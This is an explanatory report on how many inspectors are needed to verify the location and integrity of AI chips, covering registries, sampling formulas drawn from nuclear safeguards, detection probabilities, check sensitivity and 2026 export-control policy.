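# How many inspectors it takes to verify AI hardware

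## What do hardware inspectors check, and what counts as catching circumvention?

Verifying AI hardware means confirming that the chips behind advanced AI systems are where their owners say they are and that nobody has altered them. An AI chip is a processor designed for the repetitive arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia's H100 and H200 are among the best known. Owners mount these chips in servers and keep the servers in data centres, which are buildings with enough power and cooling for thousands of chips. Inspectors compare the chips they find there with a registry, a list of declared chips with their identifiers, owners and locations. Circumvention is any attempt by an owner to escape a rule by moving, replacing or altering declared chips, or by keeping other chips off the registry.

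Proposals for inspections come from two settings, one of which is the enforcement of export controls. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China and some other countries, but chips imported legally into one country can end up in another. Inspectors in this setting only need to check whether the buyer still has the chips at the approved address.

The other setting is an international agreement under which states would limit or supervise AI development. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list data-centre inspections among ten ways of detecting a breach of such an agreement in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Inspections need the consent of the suspected state because inspectors have to be let in, whereas satellite images and customs records need little or none. The two settings may overlap. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying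 International Agreements on AI* that if exporters could verify how foreign buyers use their chips, governments might be able to replace some country-wide bans with narrower rules.

### Diverted, tampered and undeclared chips

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes on-site inspections under a hypothetical agreement. States would report the identifier and location of every cutting-edge AI chip to an international organisation and ensure that the chips keep certain design features. Baker uses the scheme as an illustration, not a recommendation, to show that methods with a track record in nuclear arms control could verify such an agreement. Inspectors would check data centres and storage sites for diverted, tampered-with or undeclared chips. They would also inspect chip factories, plants that destroy old chips and suspicious locations elsewhere.

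In a diversion inspection, inspectors check whether declared chips are still at the site. They pick identifiers at random from the site's registry entries, and the operator takes them to those chips. Suppose a data centre has 5,000 chips on the registry and the owner has secretly sold 500 of them. Inspectors who ask to see 50 chips will, on average, pick five that are missing. The owner could claim that those five were shipped to another site last week. To counter this, Baker proposes a minimum holding period, which would require a site to keep each chip for a set time before shipping it on.

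A tampering inspection also begins with a random draw, but inspectors have to examine each chip they draw, not just confirm that it is there. Suppose the agreement requires each chip to log its work, and an owner disables the log on a few thousand chips. A diversion inspection would pass them all, because each is in its rack with the right identifier. Rules about what chips compute may depend on examining the chips themselves, since a log is of little use if the owner can disable it unnoticed.

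To find undeclared chips, inspectors search the building instead of working through the registry. For example, a data centre might have 5,000 chips on the registry but 5,600 in its server rooms. Baker would have inspectors count the chips, read the identifiers of some of them, search areas that supposedly hold none, and compare the building with its declared layout to check for secret rooms. Meanwhile, some of the team would watch the exits so that nobody could move chips out of a room just before the inspectors reach it. If the whole building is undeclared, inspectors can't do any of this until a satellite image or an informant reveals it.

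Inspectors who draw chips at random from a registry can't select one that the registry doesn't list, however many draws they make. From here on, "bad chip" therefore means only a declared chip that is missing, replaced or altered.

### Why inspectors sample

Checking every chip in a large fleet would catch every bad chip the check can detect, but it would be an enormous job. It is also unnecessary for the violations that governments worry about most, because those involve many chips. Baker and colleagues confine their analysis to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. In the earlier work, Baker put a serious violation at 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year, and noted for comparison that training PaLM, a Google large language model, took about 6,000 chips and two months.

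If someone removes 10,000 chips from a fleet of a million, one in every hundred registry entries has no chip behind it, and inspectors checking entries at random will find a missing chip fairly soon. But to have a 90% chance of finding a single missing chip among a million, they would have to check 900,000 entries. Baker makes the same caveat, that random sampling works well when the compliant items do not vastly outnumber the bad ones.

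Nuclear inspectors face this limit too. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, designs its safeguards to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of material. Baker mentions reported cases in Yugoslavia and South Korea in which amounts far below that threshold left safeguarded facilities.

In staffing estimates, inspectors "catch" circumvention if they find at least one bad chip in time. They do not have to find them all, because one is enough to open an investigation, in which they can ask to see the neighbouring racks and the shipping papers and to speak to the people who handled the chips. One bad chip does not prove circumvention, because it may have broken down and gone for repair, a clerk may have mistyped its identifier, or the check may have flagged a chip with nothing wrong with it. Working out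 who is responsible, and whether it was theft or policy, comes afterwards.

An owner with something to hide might refuse access. Baker and colleagues point out that the other parties could presume that a refusal conceals a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or that the agreement could make refusal itself a violation. Without such a rule, the sampling calculations would be of little use, because the owner could withhold whichever chips would fail inspection.

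### The five choices behind a staffing estimate

Every estimate of the number of inspectors depends on five inputs, and differences in these inputs alone may explain why two estimates disagree widely. The last column of the table gives each input's value for the reference fleet, an invented example used in the later calculations.

| Input | Meaning | Reference fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet (N) | All the declared AI chips from which inspectors may draw a sample | 1 million chips, in 200 sites of 5,000 |
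| Violation size (M) | The smallest number of bad chips that the inspectors must catch | 10,000 chips |
| Detection probability (p) | The chance that inspectors find at least one bad chip if a violation of size M exists | Left open |
| Window | The period within which they must catch a violation with probability p | Six months |
| Sensitivity (q) | The chance that a check of a bad chip reveals that it is bad | Left open |

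The reference fleet is hypothetical. Its violation size is 10,000 chips, which is the lower end of Baker's range and 1% of the fleet. A violator could take that many by emptying two sites or by removing 50 chips from each of the 200 sites.

The violation size is a political decision, and it could be much lower than 10,000 chips. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that rents too much computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) converts the limit to the output of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The limit applies to rented computing, not missing hardware. But if a government wanted inspectors to notice the loss of 750 chips, the violation size would be less than a tenth of the reference fleet's, and inspectors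 would have to make many more checks.

With a six-month window, inspectors could meet their target and still arrive after the forbidden model was finished, because a training run like PaLM's would be over in two months. A 30-day window would largely close that gap, but inspectors would have to complete a full sample about twelve times a year instead of twice.

Choosing a detection probability means choosing how much risk to accept. At 90%, a figure Baker uses, one in ten violations of exactly the minimum size would go unnoticed for a whole window; larger violations would be more likely to be caught. An inspectorate has only partial control over sensitivity. It can choose a quick check or a thorough one, but the result also depends on what the violator has done. Inspectors would easily notice an empty slot but might miss a subtly altered chip or a worthless substitute with a copied label.

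These inputs first determine the number of checks, which is easy to confuse with the number of visits or people. A check is the examination of one chip. A visit is one trip by a team to one site, where the team makes as many checks as it has time for. If four inspectors examine 100 chips at one site, they make 100 checks in one visit. If those chips were spread across 50 sites, the team would still make 100 checks, but it would need 50 visits and would have to travel between sites. In the reference fleet, visiting every site once in each window takes 400 visits a year, whether the inspectors examine one chip per site or a thousand.

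Turning either figure into a number of inspectors also requires knowing how long a visit takes and how much of the year an inspector can spend on visits. The usual unit of inspection effort is the inspector-day, which is one inspector's working day, including travel and reporting.

### What exists in late 2026

No international agreement provides for inspectors of AI chips. Under export controls, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) inspects some foreign buyers, but much of the rest of the inspection system is very new or not yet law.

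The main bill is the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, though Congress had not yet passed the package.

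That may not require inspectors. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one of several acceptable mechanisms, so the department could comply using software alone. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, objects that "periodic" does not guarantee surprise. The objection looks right, and Baker also wants visits at short notice and random times, because an owner who knows the date can prepare. The same version allows but does not require the department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, which would be the nearest thing to an official registry.

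On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose business is renting out AI chips, to install its Fleet Intelligence software, though the law does not yet require this, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software lets Nvidia verify the identity and location of chips during BIS inspections. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, or about a tenth of the reference fleet, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery. It has not disclosed how it would enforce any of this, and because it would be inspecting its own customers, it has an interest in finding that they comply.

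The November licensing rule adds mostly paperwork. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes new duties to investigate customers and a requirement for monthly reports from American-headquartered recipients in five countries where the department sees a high risk of diversion. One of the five is Malaysia. The Vanguard USA reports that its trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Disclosures like these could feed a registry, but someone would still have to visit the sites to check them.

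In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The channel was still not operational in mid-November, according to the broadcaster VOA. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding.

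None of these reported results gives anyone the right to enter a data centre or ask for a chip by its identifier. An incident channel is useful because it lets one government tell the other that something has gone wrong, but each side must still take the other's word about its hardware. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) lists only tariff issues as unfinished business for the next meeting between Trump and Xi, which was due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

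## How many chips must be checked for a chosen chance of detection?

To have a 90% chance of catching a violation in the reference fleet of a million chips, inspectors must check about 230 chips in each six-month window. That number depends almost entirely on the share of chips that are in violation. If 1% of the registry entries have no matching chip, checking a couple of hundred entries at random will usually find at least one of them, whether the fleet has a hundred thousand chips or a hundred million.

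### Deriving the sample size

Suppose that M chips in a fleet of N are bad. If inspectors draw one entry at random from the registry, the chance that the chip is bad is M/N, and the chance that it is good is 1 − M/N. In the reference fleet these are 1% and 99%. Suppose also, for simplicity, that inspectors may draw the same chip twice, so that every draw has the same odds. The chance that two draws both miss is then 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, and the chance that n draws all miss is

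(1 − M/N)^n

Inspectors want this to be no larger than 1 − p, the risk of failure that they have accepted. Setting the two equal and taking natural logarithms (ln) gives the number of checks:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

For a 90% chance of detection in the reference fleet, inspectors need to check ln(0.1) / ln(0.99) = −2.3026 / −0.01005 ≈ 229.1 chips. They should round this up to 230, because 229 checks would leave them just short of the target. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from a Washington think tank, uses the same formula and inputs but rounds down to 229.

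The calculation counts finding a single bad chip as detection. The IAEA (1982) follows the same rule in the statistical volume of its *Safeguards Technical Manual*, because this rule keeps the number of inspections as low as possible. A government worried about clerical errors might act only after inspectors find two bad chips, but they would then need 388 checks instead of 230 for the same 90% chance of detection.

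### What changes the number of checks

When the bad share is small, ln(1 − M/N) is very close to −M/N, and the formula simplifies to

n ≈ (N/M) × ln(1/(1 − p))

For the reference fleet, the approximation gives 230.3 chips instead of 229.1. A sample contains n × M/N bad chips on average, so for a 90% chance of finding at least one, inspectors need a sample large enough to contain 2.3 bad chips on average. A sample of 100 chips from the reference fleet would contain one bad chip on average, but 37% of such samples would contain none.

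The table applies the full formula to the reference fleet. The second column shows the average number of bad chips the sample must contain, and the last two columns show checks per year, calculated as checks per window times windows per year.

| Detection probability (p) | ln(1/(1 − p)) | Checks per window | Checks per year, six-month window | Checks per year, 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
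| 50% | 0.69 | 69 | 138 | 828 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 230 | 460 | 2,760 |
| 95% | 3.00 | 299 | 598 | 3,588 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 459 | 918 | 5,508 |

A 99% chance of detection requires twice as many checks as a 90% chance. The first 230 checks miss one violation in ten, and another 230 miss one in ten of those, which leaves one in a hundred. A third batch of 230 would raise the chance of detection to 99.9%. To be certain of finding a bad chip, inspectors would have to check 990,001 chips, one more than the number of good ones.

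The number of checks is more sensitive to the violation size, M, than to the chosen chance of detection. Halving M from 10,000 to 5,000 chips doubles the checks needed for a 90% chance of detection, from 230 to 460. Catching the loss of 750 chips, roughly the limit in the November 2026 licensing rule, with the same 90% chance would take 3,069 checks per window. That is more than 13 times the number needed for 10,000 chips, and far more than would be needed to raise the chance of detecting a 10,000-chip loss to 99%.

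Fleet size matters only because M, the size of the violation, is a fixed number of chips. If the fleet grew to 10 million while M stayed at 10,000, the bad share would fall to 0.1% and inspectors would need 2,302 checks. If M stayed at 1% of the fleet, 230 would still be enough. But there is no obvious reason for M to grow with the fleet, because training a dangerous model does not take more chips when other people buy more. It may well take fewer as each chip becomes more powerful. If the fleet doubled in size and its chips doubled in power, a violator would need half as many chips, so the bad share would fall to 0.25% and inspectors would need about 920 checks instead of 230.

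### What a shorter window buys

Inspectors detect violations sooner with 30-day windows than with six-month windows, but they must make six times as many checks a year. If 10,000 chips stay missing for a whole year, two six-month samples already have a 99% chance of finding a gap by the end of it. With 30-day windows, inspectors would sample six times during a six-month violation, and the chance of missing it every time would be one in a million. That is more assurance than most governments would pay for, so the extra checks are worthwhile mainly for catching short violations.

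Suppose an owner takes 10,000 chips for a two-month training run, about as long as PaLM's, and then puts them back. With 30-day windows, the chips would be missing for two full samples, and the chance of detection would be 99%. With six-month windows, the chance would depend on how inspectors scheduled the 230 checks in each window. If they made all the checks in one short burst, the burst would have a one in three chance of falling within the two months, and the overall chance of detection would be 30%. If they spread the checks evenly, about 77 would fall within the two months, and the chance of detection would be 54%.

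Spreading the checks out doesn't increase the number needed, though it may require more travel. CNAS proposes drawing a new random set of chips every two weeks, which would come close to an even spread.

### Drawing without replacement

In practice inspectors would not check the same chip twice in one sample. Each good chip they examine leaves fewer good chips on the list, so the chance that the next one is bad rises slightly. The exact probability of missing every bad chip comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

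P(miss) = C(N − M, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b items from a. The top of the fraction counts the samples that contain only good chips, and the bottom counts all possible samples. It is often easier to multiply the chances draw by draw:

P(miss) = (N − M)/N × (N − M − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − M − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

If 10 of the 100 chips in a server room are bad, the first chip drawn at random is good with probability 90/100. If it is good, the second is good with probability 89/99, and if both are good, the third is good with probability 88/98. The chance of having missed every bad chip is 10.9% after 19 draws and 9.5% after 20. Inspectors who want a 90% chance of detection therefore need to check 20 chips, while the formula for sampling with replacement gives 22.

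Nobody can easily solve the exact equation for n by hand, so nuclear inspectors use an approximation. Instead of following each draw and asking whether it hits a bad chip, follow each bad chip and ask whether it ends up in the sample. Inspectors draw n chips out of N, so any one bad chip stays out of the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If the M bad chips escaped independently of one another, all of them would escape with probability (1 − n/N)^M. Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for n gives

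n ≈ N × (1 − (1 − p)^(1/M))

The IAEA manual uses this formula, writing β for 1 − p. In one of its worked examples, a fuel plant has 12,000 containers holding 20 kg of uranium each. The inspectors must have a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kg, which a thief could take by emptying 75 containers. The formula gives 469.87, so they check 470 containers. The logarithm formula would give 478.

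The IAEA's approximation slightly overstates the number of checks needed. It assumes that each bad chip escapes the sample independently of the others. In fact, if one bad chip escapes, all n checks fall on the other N − 1 chips, so each remaining bad chip is slightly more likely to be checked. The manual corrects most of this error by replacing N with N − (M − 1)/2, which lowers the answer for the 100-chip room from 21 checks to 20.

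The next table compares the three calculations for a 90% chance of detection.

| Fleet and bad chips | Logarithm formula | IAEA formula | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million chips, 10,000 bad | 230 | 231 | 230 |
| 5,000 chips, 50 bad | 230 | 226 | 224 |
| 100 chips, 10 bad | 22 | 21 | 20 |
| 100 chips, 1 bad | 230 | 90 | 90 |

For the reference fleet, the choice of formula makes no practical difference, because drawing 230 chips from a million barely changes the proportion of bad chips among the rest. The logarithm formula fails when the sample is a large part of the fleet. In the last row, it gives 230 checks for a room with only 100 chips. The IAEA formula is exact when there is a single bad chip.

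In *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) replaced the approximation with the exact distribution in a program for South Korea's own inspections and obtained smaller samples for a fuel plant. The reduction seems modest. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, by Krieger and Burr, finds that a calculation based on the exact formula gives a sample at most three items smaller than the IAEA's in any case relevant to safeguards. Three fewer checks may be welcome if each one means sending a plutonium sample to a laboratory, but in a fleet of a million chips, uncertainty about M changes the number of checks needed by hundreds.

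### Chips that differ in power

All these formulas count every chip equally. *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (Jaech and Donoho, 1989) points out that the usual IAEA formula assumes that every item contains the same weight of nuclear material, which is rarely quite true. A similar problem arises with chip fleets, because owners run older models alongside new ones.

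Suppose a government defines the violation size as the computing power of 10,000 ordinary chips, and 200,000 of the million chips in the fleet are a newer model with twice the power. A violator would need to remove only 5,000 of the newer chips. The bad share would be 0.5%, and 230 checks spread over the whole fleet would have a 68% chance of finding one, compared with 90% if 10,000 ordinary chips were removed.

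The IAEA method for mixed stocks is to sort the items into groups, called strata, and to sample each group as if the entire violation were hidden there. In this example inspectors would check 93 of the newer chips and 185 of the older ones, 278 in all. This meets the target however the violator divides the removals between the groups. If half the computing power came from each group, for example, inspectors would have about a 31% chance of missing the violation in either group and just under a 10% chance of missing it in both. The same holds in the manual's example of a plant with seven groups of material and a 95% target, where the chance of missing a 1,500 kg loss was between 4.3% and 4.9% under three different ways of splitting it.

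The manual also treats the problem as a game, in which the violator decides which items to falsify and the inspector decides how many to check in each group. The solution uses the logarithm formula and gives almost the same sample sizes, such as 479 containers instead of 470 for the largest item in the inspectors' workload. A violator therefore gains little from knowing how many chips inspectors will check, as long as the particular chips remain secret until the draw. This holds only if inspectors draw from the full list. If they visit a few sites and sample only there, the odds of detection are different, especially if the bad chips are concentrated at other sites.

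### What a clean result proves

Checking 230 chips gives inspectors a 90% chance of finding a bad chip if there is a violation. If they find nothing wrong, the chance that the fleet is compliant also depends on how likely a violation was before the inspection, so it isn't necessarily 90%. CNAS describes the sample as giving "90 percent confidence" that large-scale smuggling has not occurred, which is easily read as a 90% chance of compliance.

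Imagine 1,000 fleets like the reference fleet, of which 100 have 10,000 bad chips each and 900 are fully compliant. Inspectors take 230 chips from each. They catch about 90 of the 100 violators and miss 10. If checks never flag a good chip, all 900 compliant fleets also come back clean. Inspectors then have 910 clean results, 10 of which conceal a violation, so a clean result leaves a 1.1% chance of violation. In general, if v is the chance of violation before the inspection, the chance that remains after a clean result is

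v(1 − p) / (v(1 − p) + 1 − v)

With v at 10% and p at 90%, this is 0.01/0.91, or 1.1%. The answer depends heavily on v. A government that thinks its rival is 50% likely to be cheating would still put the chance of a violation at 9% after the same clean result, and would need a detection probability of 99% to bring it down to 1%. A government that started at 1% would end at 0.1%. Two parties to an agreement can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same inspection result is enough evidence of compliance.

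Nuclear inspectors already allow for this to some extent. According to Lee and colleagues, the IAEA accepts a higher chance of missing a diversion in states with more credibility and at less sensitive facilities. This is reasonable because if inspectors made 69 checks in a trusted state with a prior suspicion of 1%, and 299 checks in a less trusted one with a prior suspicion of 10%, clean results would leave a chance of violation of roughly half a percent in both. But v is a judgement that no inspectorate can measure, and few states would sign an agreement that stated how likely each of them was to cheat. Inspections may also lower v, if owners decide that a 90% chance of being caught is too high.

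A clean result reveals less about violations below the chosen size. With 230 checks in the reference fleet, inspectors would have a 68% chance of noticing 5,000 bad chips but only a 21% chance of noticing 1,000. The IAEA manual has a formula for turning a clean sample into an upper limit on the number of defects:

U = 0.5 × (1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)) × (2N − n + 1)

Here c is the confidence level, which again describes how often the method would work, not this particular fleet. After 230 clean checks, the upper limit is about 9,960 bad chips at 90% confidence, 12,900 at 95%, and 19,800 at 99%. For the same sample, higher confidence means a weaker claim about the fleet. None of these limits is near zero, so a careful inspectorate would report that it had found no sign of a large violation instead of certifying that every chip was in place.

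Repeated clean results are more persuasive than a single one. If the initial chance of a violation is 10%, two clean windows in a row would reduce the chance of a continuing violation to about 0.1%. They would provide very little evidence about a violation that began after the second sample, so inspections have to continue for as long as the rule is in force.

### What has to be true for the formula to work

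The first requirement is a complete registry, but nuclear history gives good reason to doubt that one will exist. Baker found that safeguards designed around declared nuclear facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections.

Selection also has to be random. The IAEA manual warns inspectors against choosing items that are easy to reach, since a violator would then tamper only with the ones that are hard to reach. It also warns them against trusting their own ability to pick at random. Inspectors should instead number every item from 1 to N and draw the sample using a random number table, a calculator or a computer. In one example, they need 48 of 360 items and have to draw 51 numbers because three are repeats. For chips, the registry would supply the numbering.

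Violators must also be unable to predict the draw. The manual's method, written in 1982 for pocket calculators, starts from a seed with as many digits as N, so for 360 items there are fewer than 1,000 possible lists. An owner who knew the method could generate them all in advance on any modern computer. A chip inspectorate could easily use an unpredictable generator instead, and it should keep the resulting list secret until the owner no longer has time to move chips.

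The owner then has to produce every chip the inspectors select. If the owner says a chip is away for repair and the inspectors choose another, no number of checks will reveal a missing one. A chip the owner cannot produce must count as a failed check until someone accounts for it. CNAS suggests that a failure could lead to an investigation of the current and previous owners, a visit to the premises, or an order blocking the owner from buying more controlled chips.

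Honest owners would sometimes fail the check too. If one registry entry in a thousand were wrong through carelessness, a sample of 230 would contain at least one error in about a fifth of fully compliant fleets. An inspectorate that treated every error as a violation would spend much of its time on clerical mistakes, so it needs a quick way to resolve them that violators cannot exploit.

Finally, the formula assumes that inspectors recognize every bad chip they check. In *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann describe this formula as the usual first step in nuclear safeguards, then enlarge the sample to allow for measuring instruments that miss some defects. For AI chips, 230 is likewise a minimum, and the number needed rises with the chance that an inspector examines a bad chip and passes it.

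## How long does one check take, and how often does it miss?

An inspector would probably need about ten minutes to read a chip's identity and look it over, though nobody seems to have published a timed trial on AI chips. In comparable visual inspections, inspectors miss roughly 15% to 30% of defects. At that rate, the reference fleet would need about 270 to 330 checks instead of 230.

### What a check can consist of

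The fastest check is to match a chip's serial number against the registry. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for verifying rules on AI training, notes that makers often burn the number into the chip, where inspectors can read it both physically and electronically. A match shows that the owner still has the chip, but not that it is unaltered.

Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, writing for CNAS, propose using a plug-in scanner to read the chip's number and a high-resolution camera to look for tampering. They assume this would take staff "likely under 10 minutes" per chip, once the owner has removed the chip and posted it to a government office. In a data centre, someone first has to find the server, and may have to shut it down and open it.

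A proper search for physical damage takes longer. Shavit argues that most attacks on hardware leave damage that an owner would struggle to hide from a later inspection, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. But inspectors still have to notice it. Judi See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* describes a trial in which 82 inspectors examined 140 nuclear weapon parts for eight kinds of defect. They caught 85% of the defective parts and wrongly rejected 35% of the good ones. Nobody had tried to hide those defects, so inspectors looking for deliberate tampering might do worse.

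The time a check takes and its error rate both depend heavily on the difficulty of the task. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* gives typical error rates of 20% to 30%, but about one in a thousand for very simple accept-or-reject decisions. Reading a serial number is probably almost that simple. The paper also recommends no more than two hours of continuous inspection, which is enough for about a dozen chips at ten minutes each. For a thorough search, R&D World gives 45 minutes as the time to scan every surface of one part at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory.

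Seals save time, because an inspector can look at the seal instead of the whole chip. But an intact seal is weak evidence that no one has tampered with the chip. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, examined 79 seals and found ways to defeat all of them.

Inspectors can also check a chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how this works on Nvidia chips. Each chip has a unique cryptographic key and produces a signed report on its firmware. The inspector's computer checks the signature, then compares the measurements in the report with a list of allowed values. This single check confirms both the chip's identity and its firmware version.

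The computing takes seconds at most. *ExclaveFL* (2024) measured less than 7 milliseconds to fetch a signed report from an AMD processor. On an ordinary PC, *TPM-Attest* (2026) measured 15 seconds for a first full reading, which included a log of about 8,000 entries, and 3 seconds for a repeat. Neither test used an AI chip, but even if the computing took ten times as long on one, reaching the chip and connecting to it would take longer.

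A valid signature is not conclusive. Shavit warns that an owner with unlimited physical access can undermine the mechanisms that produce it, so he wants inspectors to check the hardware as well as the logs. The list of allowed values may also be incomplete. *EnclaveX* (2026) timed readings from a server with an Nvidia H200. The verification software did not recognise every measurement in the chip's report, so the researchers skipped the unknown ones. Skipping them did not matter in a speed test, but an inspector who did the same could miss an alteration.

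*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI systems from hostile states, recommends that buyers test a sample of AI chips before accepting them, for example to confirm that the chips reject unsigned firmware. For critical hardware, it also recommends X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests, both before first use and periodically afterwards.

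X-rays could reveal a substitute chip or an added component, but probably not a small change to the circuits. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) says that X-ray imaging of a whole chip either lacks the resolution needed or requires a particle accelerator. People also misread the images. A review for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, cites a 1959 finding that experienced radiologists miss about 30% of positive cases.

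In an electrical test, inspectors compare a chip's signals with those of a known good chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) puts the smallest detectable change at a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so if the same limit applied, a change to several million of them could go unnoticed. The time per chip would depend on the equipment, and inspectors would probably have to remove the chip from its server.

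Destructive examination is the slowest option and the best documented. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues compared microscope images of four chips with their design plans. One team had secretly changed each plan in ten places. The other team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the chip with the smallest features. Each chip took 23 to 53 hours of imaging and 2 to 5 hours of analysis.

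Those hours covered only one or two square millimetres per chip, whereas a large AI chip has an area of roughly 800 square millimetres. At the rate for the most advanced of the four chips, imaging a whole AI chip would take one microscope about 30,000 hours, or more than three years, and current AI chips have much finer features. Inspectors would therefore have to choose small areas to examine.

They would also have to choose very few chips, because destroying 230 of them at $40,000 each, the price CNAS assumes, would cost $9.2 million per window. Destroying five would give only a 5% chance of including one of the 10,000 bad chips in the reference fleet. One chip could be enough if a factory had altered every chip of that model, but *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a factory might alter only part of a batch.

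*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates physical inspection as labour-intensive but deployable today. It cites an auditing framework whose highest level includes destructive testing, but the framework's developers consider that level not yet feasible. For routine sampling, a realistic check therefore consists of checking the serial number and the signed firmware report and looking carefully at the hardware.

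### Adding sensitivity to the formula

If checks have a sensitivity of q, a random draw exposes a violation only when the chip is bad and the check reveals it, which happens with probability qM/N. Putting this in place of M/N gives

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − qM/N)

If the sensitivity q is 0.5 in the reference fleet, inspectors need ln(0.1) / ln(0.995) ≈ 459.4 checks, rounded up to 460. Halving the sensitivity has the same effect as halving the violation size. The last column of the table shows what happens if inspectors ignore the lower sensitivity and stop at 230 checks.

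| Sensitivity (q) | Checks for a 90% chance of detection | Chance of detection with 230 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | 90% |
| 0.85 | 270 | 86% |
| 0.7 | 328 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 460 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 2,302 | 21% |
| 0 | No number is enough | 0% |

Ordinary human error is therefore affordable. Inspectors as good as those in See's trial would need only 40 extra checks.

This works only if misses are independent, so that each bad chip in the sample gives inspectors a separate chance of detection. Suppose q is 0.5 because hurried inspectors overlook half of the damage. Each bad chip they draw then has its own 50% chance of being caught, and 460 checks are enough. Suppose instead that the owner has altered all the bad chips in one of two equally likely ways, and that the test always reveals the first and never the second. The average sensitivity is still 50%, but the test will either catch every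 bad chip in the sample or miss them all. The chance of detection is 45% after 230 checks and 49.5% after 460, and more checks can never raise it above 50%.

Inspectors therefore need to know the sensitivity for each class of alteration, not just the average. Dorschel and colleagues found that some altered circuits look the same as the originals even in microscope images. If a test cannot detect a class of alteration, q is zero for that class, and only a different kind of test will help.

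Having a second inspector check the same chip may not help much either. If their misses were independent, two inspectors who each caught 85% of bad chips would together catch almost 98%. See tried a phased inspection guided by inspectors' confidence and found it was not an effective way to improve accuracy. One likely explanation is that people overlook the same inconspicuous defects.

### Many quick checks or fewer thorough ones

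Suppose an inspectorate has 100 hours to check the reference fleet in one window. A quick check takes 10 minutes and has a sensitivity of 0.5, while a thorough one takes 45 minutes and has a sensitivity of 0.9. The times come from CNAS and R&D World, and the sensitivities are invented. The table shows the chance of detecting that 10,000 chips have been altered, first if both checks can reveal the alteration and then if only the thorough one can.

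| Use of the 100 hours | Number of checks | Both checks can reveal it | Only the thorough check can |
|---|---|---|---|
| All quick | 600 | 95% | 0% |
| All thorough | 133 | 70% | 70% |
| Half the hours on each | 300 quick, 66 thorough | 88% | 45% |

When both checks can reveal the alteration, the quick one is much better. Bad chips are rare, so the better check is the one with more sensitivity per minute of work. The quick check provides 5 percentage points per minute and the thorough one provides 2. Inspectors would have to finish the thorough check in 18 minutes for it to match the quick one.

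The comparison changes if reaching a chip takes a long time, because inspectors spend that time on every check. With another half hour per chip to find and open the server, the two methods would be almost equal. Beyond about 34 minutes, the thorough check would be better, because reading the firmware would add little to the time already spent reaching the chip.

Dividing the hours seems like the sensible choice. It lowers the chance of catching an obvious violation from 95% to 88%, but it gives inspectors a reasonable chance of finding an alteration that the quick check would always miss.

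### False alarms as workload

A false alarm is a check that flags a compliant chip, and someone has to investigate each one. If an inspectorate makes 10,000 checks with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it can expect about 10 investigations. At ten minutes each, the checks take about 1,667 hours. If each investigation takes two working days, or 16 hours, they add 160 hours, about a tenth of the time spent on checks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the 100 investigations would take almost as long as the checks.

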